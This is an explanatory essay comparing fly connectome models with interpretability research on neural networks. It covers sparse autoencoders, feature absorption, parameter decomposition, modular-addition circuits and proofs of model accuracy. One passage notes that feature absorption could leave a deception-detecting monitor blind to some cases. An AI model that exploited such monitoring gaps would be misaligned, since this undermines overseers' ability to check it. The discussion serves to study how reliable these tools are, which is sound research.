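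This is probably the best evidence that wiring can reveal how a circuit works. But the team also had to know the circuit's purpose, and biologists understand the purpose of motion vision unusually well. Timothy Currier and Thomas Clandinin had less success when they compared models with recordings from the medulla, a part of the visual system with at least 100 cell types. The models largely predicted whether a cell preferred light or dark spots, but many also relied on the wrong assumption that larger neurons respond to a larger part of the visual field. Cell types that shared an input also did not necessarily respond alike.

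Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar have a theory that helps explain why some models work and others don't. They start with a "teacher" network that represents the real brain and give a "student" network the same connection weights but different cell properties. If they train the student only to perform the teacher's task, its neurons often behave quite differently from the teacher's. If they instead train it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of its other neurons usually matches too. The number of neurons they need to record depends on how many independent patterns of activity the network produces, which can be far fewer than its neurons.

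The theory fits the worm results well, since the model that succeeded there had learned from recordings. The theory is harder to apply to the nerve cord because its student network starts with exactly the right weights, while the fly maps assign both ends of fewer than half of the synaptic links to neurons.

### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

In 2026, the San Francisco company Eon Systems published a video of a virtual fly and said that an "uploaded" fly brain was controlling it. The company had combined a map of the brain, a model of part of the visual system and a simulated body, and trained the combination to walk. The company itself described the activity in the visual system as somewhat "decorative", because it had little effect on what the fly did.

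Two weeks later, Brunton and her team posted an experiment in reply, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. In *The digital sphinx*, they connected the simulated fly body to a worm's nervous system. Signals from the fly's senses passed through a trained network into the worm's 302 neurons, whose connections and cell properties stayed fixed. A second trained network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into commands for the fly's legs. Reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a reward, adjusted the two trained networks until the legs copied the movements of a real walking fly.

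The simulated fly with a worm's brain walked realistically, even though worms have no legs. Brunton's team concluded that a realistic walk is very weak evidence that the simulated brain works like a real one. They argued that the worm's wiring didn't matter and that a random network would have done just as well. A fixed network with loops turns its inputs into many different signals over time, and a flexible enough second network can usually be trained to combine these signals into correct leg movements. Srinivas Turaga of the Janelia Research Campus made a similar point about Eon's fly. Philip Shiu, now Eon's head of engineering, partly agreed and told The Transmitter that Eon's fly was "not a full blown copy of a fly."

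The *eLife* reviewers liked the demonstration but noticed that the team had not tried a random network. A worm crawls by bending its body in waves, so its wiring may have supplied a rhythm that the trained network could use for walking. One reviewer therefore doubted that the model was "scientifically meaningless". A realistic walk would not have revealed a bad model even if the team had used a fly's brain and correct sensory connections, and the same reviewer asked how anyone could have detected the problem in that case.

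Many people have built similar things for fun. After the release of the male fly's map, people posted videos of virtual flies playing *Doom* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*. Mineault found that most of the demonstrations with available code did not meaningfully use the connectome to link the senses to movement. The *Beat Saber* fly had learned one song and couldn't play others.

### Comparing real wiring with rewired wiring

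The obvious control is to train the same system with its connections shuffled. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller wired according to a map of a fly's brain, first to copy an existing controller and then with reinforcement learning. For comparison, they trained a version in which each neuron kept its number of incoming and outgoing connections but had different partners, and a standard layered network with no fly wiring. The table gives the average error in the simulated fly's orientation, in degrees, at different speeds and rates of turning.

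| Controller | 2 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, straight | 3 cm/s, turning at 4 rad/s | 3 cm/s, turning at 7 rad/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real wiring with signs and synapse counts | 4.96 | 5.57 | 6.36 | 8.29 |
| Real wiring, all connections equal | 4.91 | 5.90 | 6.93 | 11.00 |
| Rewired, all connections equal | 7.84 | 7.77 | 9.72 | 13.55 |
| Standard layered network | 6.76 | 7.18 | 8.85 | 13.90 |

The real wiring did better every time. The paper mainly compares the first and third rows, which isn't quite fair, because the rewired network had no signs or synapse counts. The second row is a better match for the third. On the hardest task, comparing those two rows reduces the real wiring's advantage from 5.3 degrees to 2.6.

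The wiring does help this controller learn, which is more than Brunton's team showed for the worm's wiring, but that doesn't mean the controller walks the way a fly does. The map covers only the brain, so a trained network replaces the whole nerve cord. Jin and colleagues also treated glutamate and histamine as excitatory, while *Pre-registered spectral and certified mixing analysis* (2026) treats both as inhibitory, as the walking-circuit simulation did for glutamate. If both are inhibitory, many connections in the controller have the wrong sign, yet it still walks well. Removing all the signs and synapse counts made no clear difference at the slowest speed. The advantage may come from something general, such as how real wiring groups related neurons together, which shuffling destroys.

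The result was less encouraging for a smaller circuit, the fly's internal compass, which is a ring of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome* (Yad and Nabila, 2026) describes an earlier study in which networks with the real wiring remembered a direction better than 24 of 30 networks with rewired connections. That could easily happen by chance ($p = 0.23$).

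The trained compass networks were also fragile. They remembered a direction to within 2 degrees, but making every weight 1% stronger or weaker raised the error to between 10 and 28 degrees. Networks trained on one version of the male fly's map also failed on another version of the same fly's map that kept more of the weak connections. A living fly's compass drifts only gradually in the dark and can hardly depend on synapses that are accurate to 1%, so a real fly probably couldn't use the solution that training found.

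Minnick and colleagues avoided the problem of training by using no trained components. In a simulated body, their network reached 95% of odour sources, while a rewired version reached 18%. A rule that the team wrote by hand calculated each turn from the difference in odour between left and right. The network mainly contributed a single number that set whether and how strongly the fly approached. In a test with three odour sources, the rewired fly reached an average of 0.1 sources, but 2.55 when the team fixed this number by hand at about its normal value. The experiment therefore shows that the real wiring produces a suitable number, and the team states clearly that it doesn't show that the wiring computes the turn.

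Reproducing a behaviour is weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism when the model has enough adjustable parts to produce that behaviour some other way. The evidence is stronger if the model also predicts things it wasn't fitted to, as Lappalainen's models did for individual neurons. The same difficulty arises when researchers judge a proposed circuit in a language model by how faithfully it reproduces the model's output.

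### What a weight file already supplies

Most of the quantities that caused trouble in these studies are available for an artificial network:

| Missing from a fly's wiring map | Where it mattered | In an artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Sign and strength of each connection | Worm, fly odour circuit | In the weight file |
| How each cell responds to its input | Crab, fly compass | In the weights and the code that runs the network |
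| Signals outside the mapped synapses | Worm neuropeptides, the giant fibre's gap junctions | None, because the code contains every route |
| Background activity and chemical state | DNa02, crab rhythms | Follows exactly from the input and any stored state |
| Links to senses and muscles | Digital sphinx | In the code that handles inputs and outputs |

A fly's synapses also change with experience, and a map of one moment can't show those changes. If an artificial network's weights change, its owner can save a new copy of them.

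Many sets of weights might give the same behaviour, but researchers can look up which set a particular artificial network has, so the uncertainty that Prinz, Bucher and Marder found doesn't arise. Researchers can also record every unit, so they don't need Beiran and Litwin-Kumar's theory to choose which ones to record. The main thing missing from the weights file is the range of inputs the network will receive in use, and some of its circuits may be active only on rare inputs.

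Having all these quantities still doesn't guarantee an explanation. *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) made this point by analysing a simulated chip as neuroscientists might analyse a brain. The chip was the MOS 6502, a 1970s processor with 3,510 transistors, running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. Jonas and Kording knew every transistor and connection and could record the whole chip at once.

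Jonas and Kording removed the chip's transistors one at a time and found some that only one of the games needed. Each transistor does the same simple job whatever the program, so it would be a mistake to call these *Donkey Kong* transistors. One game may just happen to use an operation that the others don't. They also found transistors whose activity tracked the brightness of the screen, though these had no direct role in producing the picture. The analyses revealed many patterns but did not recover the chip's organisation, in which transistors form logic gates and gates form parts such as registers and an adder.

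Some of these methods may work better on a brain than on a microprocessor, since different parts of a brain specialise in different behaviours. The chip's complete wiring map was useful, because it made the simulation possible. But Jonas and Kording could tell that their analyses had failed only because engineers had designed the chip and already knew how it worked. Nobody designed the internal organisation of a language model, so researchers have to find its equivalents of gates and registers without a diagram to check them against.

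## What counts as a unit in a fly and in a learned network

Biologists know what the fly's basic parts are, though they don't have a diagram of its gates and registers either. A language model's weight file also lists all of the model's parts, but many of these parts make poor units of explanation, and researchers don't agree on what to use instead.

### Counting cells

A membrane encloses each neuron, so an electron microscope can show where one cell ends and the next begins. Each neuron also has a nucleus, so Berg and colleagues had a second way to count the cells in the male fly's map. Neurons from the same developmental family, or hemilineage, tend to look alike and release the same transmitter.

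Most neurons also belong to a type that recurs from fly to fly. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* defines types at the finest level of organisation that researchers can reproduce across brains. Its 2023 preprint, *A consensus cell type atlas from multiple connectomes*, lists 4,179 types in one female's brain. The team found robust matches for 3,166 of them in the hemibrain, which comes from another female. They could not find many of the types previously proposed for the hemibrain, so the boundaries between types are less certain than those between cells.

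Researchers can count a neuron in any of these ways without knowing what it does. For example, the four DNb08 neurons had been named and mapped before Pugliese and colleagues activated them and saw headless flies wave their legs.

A single neuron isn't always the best unit for explaining behaviour, though. In the simulations by Pugliese and colleagues, the interneurons E1 and E2 belonged to the circuits for both DNg100, which makes real flies walk, and DNb08. If the simulations are right, "walking neuron" would be a misleading label for either interneuron. Parts of a neuron can also act separately. Matthias Meier and Alexander Borst showed in 2019 that CT1, a huge cell in the fly's visual system, has terminals for hundreds of points in the visual field, and that these terminals respond almost independently.

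Analysts often group many cells into one type and treat the type as the unit. The male map averages about 14 neurons per type, and many studies describe connections between types rather than between cells. Analysts can disagree about whether to split a type in two, but their decision doesn't change the number of neurons in the fly.

### Which units a network's function singles out

Artificial neurons are even easier to count, but many of them are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated things. Olah and colleagues described one in InceptionV1 that responded to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars.

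In some parts of a network, the choice of units is also arbitrary. Suppose that an input $x$ passes through two weight matrices with nothing in between, so that the output is $W_2W_1x$ and the units in the middle have activations $W_1x$. For any invertible matrix $R$,

$$W_2W_1 = (W_2R^{-1})(RW_1)$$

A network with the matrices $RW_1$ and $W_2R^{-1}$ therefore gives the same output as the original for every input, but has different middle units. For example, suppose the original has two middle units, one for dogs and one for cats, and $R$ rotates their activations by 45°. One new unit responds to both animals, and the second is positive for one animal and negative for the other. The network's behaviour gives no reason to prefer the original pair of units to the new pair.

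The layers of a transformer read from its residual stream and add to it through matrices. We could therefore rotate the whole stream and adjust the matrices to match without changing the network's output, provided that any step that rescales the vector treats all directions alike. The 768 numbers that a small model keeps for each token are then no more natural as units than the 768 mixtures of them that a rotation produces.

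The function $\max(0, z)$, known as a ReLU, removes most of this freedom. If we put it between the two matrices, the change of units works only if

$$\max(0, Rz) = R\max(0, z)$$

for every $z$. Take one row of $R$, with entries $r_1, r_2, \dots$. If $z$ is 1 in position $i$ and 0 elsewhere, the condition becomes $\max(0, r_i) = r_i$, so no entry can be negative. If $z$ is 1 in position $i$ and −1 in position $k$, it becomes $\max(0, r_i - r_k) = r_i$. When $r_i$ is positive, this is true only if $r_k$ is zero. Each row therefore has a single positive entry, and because $R$ is invertible, so does each column. All we can do is put the units in a different order and multiply each by a positive number, as long as we divide its outgoing weights by the same number.

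The neurons of a ReLU layer are not an arbitrary choice of unit, because the ReLU acts on each one separately, much as a membrane separates one cell from another. But a single neuron can still represent more than one thing. The unit that responds to both cats and cars, for example, comes from a network with ReLUs.

### Five features in two dimensions

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the storage of more features than there are dimensions. Elhage and colleagues' *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) made the idea popular with a very small network. It compresses a list of $n$ features, $x$, into $m$ numbers, $h$, and then tries to recover the list:

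$$h = Wx, \qquad y = \max(0,\; W^{T}h + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and $b$ to bring $y$ as close to $x$ as possible. Each column of $W$ is the direction in which the network stores one feature. If the network represents no more than $m$ features, these directions can all be at right angles to each other. With more than $m$ features, they have to overlap, as *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) notes for the same model.

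Suppose a network has five features, A to E, and only two dimensions. It can give them directions of length 1, spaced 72° apart like the corners of a regular pentagon. Neighbours then overlap by cos 72° ≈ 0.31, and features two corners apart by cos 144° ≈ −0.81. These overlaps are the off-diagonal entries of $W^TW$, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) calls the interference matrix. The table shows what happens when every feature has a bias of −0.31.

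| Active features | $W^Th$ for A, B, C, D, E | Output for A, B, C, D, E |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 | 0.69, 0, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and B (neighbours) | 1.31, 1.31, −0.50, −1.62, −0.50 | 1, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
| A and C (two corners apart) | 0.19, 0.62, 0.19, −0.50, −0.50 | 0, 0.31, 0, 0, 0 |

When only A is active, the bias and the ReLU remove all the interference, though they also weaken A. But when A and C are both active, their directions add up to a vector that points exactly along B, so the output contains B instead of A and C.

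Superposition is therefore worthwhile only when few features are active at once. If each of the five is active 5% of the time, independently of the others, two or more are active together for about 2% of inputs. If each is active 20% of the time, that rises to 26%. Larger networks have more room, because random directions in 768 dimensions typically overlap by only about 0.04. Such a network could store far more than 768 features with little interference between any two.

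The pentagon also shows how polysemantic neurons arise. The first of the two dimensions is positive for A, B and E and negative for C and D, so a researcher who looked only at that dimension would see it respond to three unrelated things. Elhage and colleagues expected real networks to have superposition and a mixture of clean and polysemantic neurons, but were much less sure that the geometry would carry over.

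### Training a sparse dictionary

If this picture is right, researchers should look for the feature directions instead of reading individual neurons. The most common tool is the sparse autoencoder, a small extra network that they train on a large network's activations. It has an encoder, which turns an activation vector $x$ into a longer list of feature activations $f$, and a decoder, which tries to rebuild $x$ from them:

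$$f = \max(0,\; W_{e}x + b_{e}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{d}f + b_{d}$$

The columns of $W_d$ are the dictionary. Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x}\rVert^2 + \lambda\sum_i f_i$$

The first term measures how much of the activation the dictionary does not reconstruct. The second penalises feature activity, and a larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction. Researchers usually fix the length of each dictionary column at 1, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by shrinking every $f_i$ and lengthening the columns to compensate. Some versions drop the penalty and keep only the $k$ most active features.

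In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight dictionaries for the small language model GPT-2. They ran the model on 300 million tokens of web text and recorded the 768 numbers in the residual stream at layer 8 for each token. The dictionaries ranged in size from 768 to 98,304 features, but each used an average of only 35 to 44 per token.

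The order of the features in a dictionary is arbitrary, and so is their scale unless training fixes it. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) lists both ambiguities and warns against treating a sparse autoencoder as if it revealed a unique set of features. Arbitrary order and scale are not serious problems, because the neurons of a ReLU layer can also be reordered and rescaled. It matters more whether different dictionaries contain different features. Mathematicians have proved that a sparse dictionary is unique under certain conditions, for instance if its directions don't overlap too much. But according to *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), it is poorly understood whether the dictionaries people train on language models meet these conditions.

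### Splitting and absorption

A feature in a small dictionary often becomes several features in a larger one, which is called feature splitting. In the best-known example, from 2023, a feature for base64 (a way of writing data as text) split into separate features for letters, digits and encoded ordinary text. Splitting may be harmless. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports one feature for words that start with a lowercase "l" and another for words that start with a capital "L", and notes that a single feature might suit one purpose and the pair another.

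They also found a worse problem, which they named feature absorption. One dictionary for the language model Gemma 2 2B had a feature that seemed to detect words starting with "S", but it did not activate on the word "short". A separate feature for "short" did. Its direction overlapped with the "starts with S" direction only about a fifth as much as the main feature's did, but it was about five times as active, so it contributed roughly the same amount. Deleting the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the model's ability to name the first letter. When the team first removed the "starts with S" part of its direction, deleting the rest had no significant effect.

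This happens because it lowers the loss. Suppose that a network stores a general feature and a specific one at right angles, both with length 1, and that the specific feature only ever appears together with the general one. An accurate dictionary has one entry for each direction. When both features are present, each entry has an activation of 1, and the penalty is $2\lambda$. If the specific entry instead points halfway between the two directions, it can rebuild the same vector alone with an activation of $\sqrt{2}$, so the penalty falls to about $1.41\lambda$ with no loss of accuracy. The general entry must then be inactive whenever the specific feature appears.

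Chanin and colleagues produced this result in a toy model whose true features they had chosen. One feature was active 25% of the time and another 5% of the time. The autoencoder recovered both perfectly when they were independent, but it showed absorption when the rarer feature appeared only alongside the more common one. With these frequencies, my simplified calculation above would give the wrong dictionary an average penalty about 10% lower than that of the right one.

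The team then tested hundreds of dictionaries for language models and found absorption in all of them, with more in larger and sparser ones. Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, proved more generally that in an optimal dictionary of this kind, no feature is active only when another one is. Such a dictionary can't have both "base64" and "digits in base64" as ordinary entries, even if the network stores them that way. Splitting is therefore poor evidence about how a network organises its concepts.

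### Whether a bigger dictionary would settle it

Leask and colleagues asked whether any dictionary provides "canonical units", a set that is unique, complete and atomic (no unit divides into smaller ones). To test completeness, they added features from a dictionary of 1,536 to one of 768, one at a time. The 657 features unlike anything in the smaller dictionary, including one for the phrase "make sure", mostly improved its reconstruction, so it had been missing information. The reconstruction error also kept falling as the dictionaries grew, from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304, so there was no obvious size at which to stop.

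To test whether features are atomic, the team trained a second autoencoder on the 49,152 directions of one dictionary. It had 2,304 features and used about four of them for each direction. A feature for Albert Einstein, for example, divided into parts for science, famous people, Germany and words that start with a capital "E", among others. The capital "E" part looks a lot like absorption. Given a description of the parts and five candidate features, a language model picked the right feature 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

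However, the second autoencoder explained only 55% of the variance in the directions, so these parts leave out much of what distinguishes one feature from another. It is also hard to say which dictionary has the better units, because a network could benefit from storing "Einstein" separately even if it is a combination of simpler concepts.

More recent results better support the idea of fixed features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) proved in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that if a network builds its activations from a fixed set of features, suitably trained dictionaries should recover the most common features first and add rarer ones as the dictionaries get larger. They tested this with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-feature dictionary had a match in every larger one. When they trained dictionaries on different collections of text,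 26% to 59% of the directions matched, compared with at most 15% for a standard method that doesn't look for sparse features.

Their standard for a match was an overlap of 0.7, which allows an angle of about 45° between two directions. That is a loose standard for calling two features the same, but two random directions in thousands of dimensions are very unlikely to overlap that much. Peng and colleagues also found that some general features disappeared in medium-sized dictionaries, as splitting would predict, and came back in larger ones. In their main example, the general feature no longer disappeared when they let the smaller dictionaries use as many features per text as the largest. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from limiting the number of active features too strictly.

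This doesn't necessarily contradict Dorrell's proof, which concerns a penalty on total activity. Peng and colleagues instead limited the number of active features, so an extra one adds no penalty until the limit is reached. They also studied embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector for purposes such as search, and the residual stream of a chatbot may not behave the same way. Still, their results make it harder to argue that sparse features are just products of the method.

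Even a stable feature may be a poor unit. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) argues that a good dictionary should have one feature per concept and one concept per feature, cover all the concepts, contain no unused features and need only a few features for each input. Zhang and Wang found that the features contributing most to the activations are less interpretable than average and more likely to duplicate one another. In a typical dictionary, the ten most frequently active features, out of thousands, supply about 8% of the total activity. An average over all features therefore overstates how interpretable and distinct the features are in use.

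A fly's neurons would fail most of these tests. E1 seems to serve more than one behaviour, and other cells can take over from I1 in the simulated walking circuit. Biologists still count neurons as units because they have physical boundaries, whereas the only reason to count a feature as a unit is that it is useful in an explanation.

### Taking the weights apart

Sparse dictionaries describe activations, the results of a network's computation. Since 2025, some researchers have tried to divide up the weights that do the computing. Braun and colleagues' *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) looked for components that add up to the original weights and are as simple as possible, with only a few mattering for any one input. Their method picked the most important components for each input and trained them to produce the original output alone. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025)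 reduced the computation needed by using smaller pieces and training a separate network to predict which ones matter.

Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, extended the approach to a whole language model, although a small one with four layers and 67 million parameters. They write each weight matrix as

$$W = \sum_c u_c v_c^{T} + \Delta$$

Each piece $u_cv_c^T$ measures how much of the direction $v_c$ is present in its input and adds that much of the direction $u_c$ to its output. $\Delta$ is a small remainder. Anyone can divide a matrix like this in endlessly many ways, for the same reason that we could rotate the middle units earlier, so the training has to choose between them:

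1. For each token, a separate network gives every piece an importance between 0 and 1.
2. The program weakens or removes the unimportant pieces, sometimes at random and sometimes in the combination that it finds most damaging.
3. Training adjusts the pieces and the importance scores so that the model's output changes as little as possible.
4. Penalties keep down the number of important pieces for each token and discourage pieces that are important too often.

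The damaging combinations matter because two pieces can cancel each other out. A method that only removed all the unimportant pieces together could wrongly discard both, because removing both would leave the output unchanged. Testing other combinations also prevents the method from creating a separate piece for every input, because those pieces would interfere with one another whenever several were switched on.

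The method had room for 38,912 pieces but used about 10,000, of which an average of 205 mattered for any one token. In a separate test, Bushnaq and colleagues trained versions with between half and four times as much room, and the number of pieces in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. The sparse dictionaries trained for comparison kept using nearly all their available features. A piece can also extend across several attention heads. The model has one head that mostly attends to the previous token, but the team traced this behaviour to a pair of pieces that act in several heads, so treating each head as a unit would have divided one mechanism among several units.

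This is good evidence against splitting, but the pieces don't yet reproduce the model very well. When the team kept only those with an importance above zero, the model's average prediction error rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The importance scores also fail when a search looks for combinations of "unimportant" pieces that damage the model's predictions. After 20 steps of this search, the predictions had moved moderately far from the original (a divergence of 0.83), and after 320 steps the divergence was 40. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete resistance to such searches would be desirable, since even a good description leaves out tiny effects that a search could add up, but they want much more resistance than they have.

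The method also divides only the matrices. A full account would have to explain how a neuron's nonlinear function combines the several pieces that feed into it. The team has made only a preliminary study of this.

### Whether units need to be unique

Bushnaq and colleagues admit that their pieces vary between training runs, but doubt this is entirely a fault, since a neural network may have many equally good decompositions, all faithful to the original weights. Leask and colleagues also think sparse dictionaries can be useful without being canonical, and advise trying several sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

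This is a reasonable reply, and biologists do something similar when they describe a circuit by cell in one paper and by type in another. It works because each description can be translated into the other. For example, combining the features for small and capital "L" gives the same result as a single feature for "L". Absorption is different, because a monitor that relied on the "starts with S" feature would miss "short", and the user couldn't tell this from the feature's usual behaviour. A similar gap in a feature meant to detect deception could be dangerous.

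A learned network has no unique set of units, so completeness is also harder to define. Biologists can say what share of a fly's neurons they have traced, because the total doesn't depend on their method. A researcher who had explained 99% of the features in a dictionary of 4,096 might have explained a much smaller share of a dictionary of 131,072. A more informative measure would be how well the explained parts reproduce the network's output, including on inputs not used to find those parts.

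## Small networks that have been analysed in full

Researchers can run some very small networks on every possible input and check an explanation against everything the network does. Like any network with a weight file, these networks already meet the first three of the four senses of "complete", so the remaining question is whether anyone can explain every behaviour, which is the fourth. It also matters whether researchers found a readable network or trained one to be readable, because a method that needs special training can't be applied directly to the language models people already use.

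### Addition on a circle

The best-known case is a transformer that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023). It has one layer, with four attention heads and 512 units, and about 226,000 weights. At first it memorised the training pairs and failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it began to get nearly all the others right too. This delayed improvement is known as grokking.

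The trained network places each number on a circle, like an hour on a clock face. Adding two numbers then means adding two angles, and going once round the circle has the same effect as subtracting 113. At frequency $k$, each step of 1 turns through the angle $w = 2\pi k/113$. The network represents $a$ and $b$ by the sines and cosines of their angles, and combines them as in the school identities

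$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

It then gives each possible answer $c$ a score:

$$\cos(w(a+b-c)) = \cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc)$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the correct remainder.

For a small example, take 4 + 5 with a circle of seven numbers and $k = 1$, so that each step is about 51.4°. The number 4 has a cosine of −0.90 and a sine of −0.43, and 5 has a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of −0.97. The identities give a cosine of −0.22 and a sine of 0.97 for the sum, which is the position of 2 on the circle. The scores are:

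| Possible answer | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | −0.22 | 0.62 | 1 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 |

With 113 numbers, a single frequency would give some wrong answers almost the same score as the right one, so the network adds up the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). An answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998 at frequency 14, because 8 × 14 = 112 takes it almost once round the circle. It scores poorly at some of the other frequencies, so its total is about 1.4 if all five count equally, compared with 5 for the right answer.

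Nanda and colleagues have good evidence that the network works this way. The matrix that turns the 512 units' activations into scores consists almost entirely of ten patterns, a sine and a cosine for each frequency, and the remainder is less than 0.55% of the matrix's size. The unit activations that feed these patterns closely follow the sines and cosines of $a + b$, which explain 93% to 98% of the variance. When they removed the ten matching directions from the activations, the network did worse than if it had given every answer equal probability. When they kept only those directions, the network's already tiny loss (the prediction error that training minimises) halved, so the discarded parts were slightly harmful.

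Nanda and colleagues' account of the individual units is weaker. A simple formula in the sines and cosines of one frequency explains at least 85% of the variance in 433 of the 512 units. Replacing those units with their formulas raised the loss by only 3% and left accuracy unchanged, but the other 79 units stayed as they were. A larger gap, which Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, is that the identities require multiplication, which a ReLU unit doesn't do. Nanda and colleagues showed what enters the block of units and what comes out, but not how the units turn one into the other.

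So the network comes close to completeness in the fourth sense. A short formula describes its behaviour on every input, but one step of the mechanism was still missing in 2023. Nanda and colleagues added nothing to make the network readable, although their training method helped. It included weight decay, which shrinks weights that aren't needed, and the network did not grok without this or some similar pressure. The circle method had largely formed by about 9,400 passes, and weight decay then removed most of the memorised answers. Before that, anyone examining the network would have found the circle method and the memorised answers mixed together.

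### Scoring an explanation by the proof it allows

People who understand how a network gets its answers shouldn't have to try every input to find out how often it is right. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a test by converting an explanation into a program that reads the weights and calculates a guaranteed minimum accuracy. The guarantee must hold even if the explanation is wrong, but it will then usually be too low to be useful. A good explanation gives a short proof, meaning one with few calculation steps, and a guarantee close to the true accuracy.

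The team tested this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has a single attention head, no MLP layers and about 8,300 weights. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, and copies whatever it attends to. If the input contains 63 and 60, 63 gets about 41 times as much attention as 60. The table shows some of the team's 102 kinds of proof. The third column gives the number of values that each explanation leaves unspecified.

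| Proof | Calculation steps | Values left open | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion | 99.9% |
| Check combinations of three numbers | 34 million | 16,000 | 95.3% |
| Check combinations of two numbers | 2 million | 8,000 | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder way of adding up worst cases | 2 million | 8,000 | 34.9% |
| Also simplify how attention depends on the numbers | 2 million | 4,000 | 31.6% |

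The first proof gives the best guarantee but doesn't explain how the network works. The second relies on the fact that if a network of this type is right on certain simple sequences, which contain the largest number, the last number and at most one other, it is also right on every mixture of them. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. The shorter proofs use more of the explanation of how the network works, such as the fact that attention depends almost entirely on a number's size.

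The guarantees drop because of how the method treats the parts of the network that an explanation leaves out. When interpretability researchers test a circuit, they usually set the rest of the network to zero or to its average activation. Gross and colleagues instead assume that the unexplained parts take whatever values would hurt the network's performance most, which they call pessimal ablation. This is the only safe assumption for a proof, but it quickly becomes too pessimistic. Suppose 100 unexplained parts each shift a score up or down by 0.01. If the shifts are independent, the total shift is typically about 0.1, but a proof has to allow for a shift of 1.

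Gross and colleagues could simplify the matrix that controls attention in their networks with little error. But when they simplified each of the matrices multiplied to form it, and assumed that the errors combined in the worst way, the possible error became orders of magnitude larger and the guarantee was useless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors don't build up. If so, proofs of this kind will be much harder to produce for large networks with many layers, however well people understand the networks' main mechanisms.

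By this standard, the networks are only partly explained in the fourth sense, although their task is about as simple as possible. They needed no special training to be readable, but the team chose a very simple design.

### Filling gaps in earlier explanations

Yip and colleagues used the same test to open the block of units in networks that do modular addition. They studied a variant that had learned a different method from the one Nanda and colleagues found. It averages the two positions on the circle, which gives a point at half the angle of $a + b$, and the units then have to double the angle. The following integral explains how ReLUs can do that:

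$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi} \max\Big(0,\ \cos\big(\tfrac{w(a+b)}{2}+\phi\big)\Big)\cos(wc+2\phi)\,d\phi = \tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The right side is the score for answer $c$, apart from a constant. Each unit has its own value of $\phi$ and adds one thin rectangle to an approximation of the area under the curve. With enough units, the rectangles add up to nearly the right score, so the units together carry out a multiplication that no single unit performs.

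In the network they studied most closely, this approximation is off by 3% to 5%. Their short proof could guarantee only that the error was below a limit of between 48% and 70%, depending on the frequency, partly because they had no way to show with little computation that neighbouring errors cancel. The explanation is still an advance, because it covers a step that earlier work could check only by trying every input.

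The proofs can also expose wrong explanations. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) trained 100 networks to combine two rearrangements of five objects into one. Using their explanation of how the networks worked, they proved that 45 of them were at least 95% accurate, in about a third of the time needed to try all 14,400 inputs. For roughly half of the networks, they could not prove any minimum accuracy this way. The team inspected those networks and found that many did not work as proposed.

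Another group's earlier explanation of the same kind of network gave a guarantee of 0% every time. That group had supported it by changing parts of the network and observing the effects. Wu and colleagues made the same changes to a network for which the explanation could not be true, and the results also appeared to support it. This is a serious warning because most evidence for circuits in larger networks comes from similar interventions. However, a low guarantee doesn't prove that an explanation is wrong, because a better proof based on the same explanation might give a higher guarantee.

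### From ten parameters to 432

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which also funded the work of Gross and colleagues, set an even stricter standard in January 2026. ARC's *AlgZoo* is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, or learned numbers. The largest network that ARC believes it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters.

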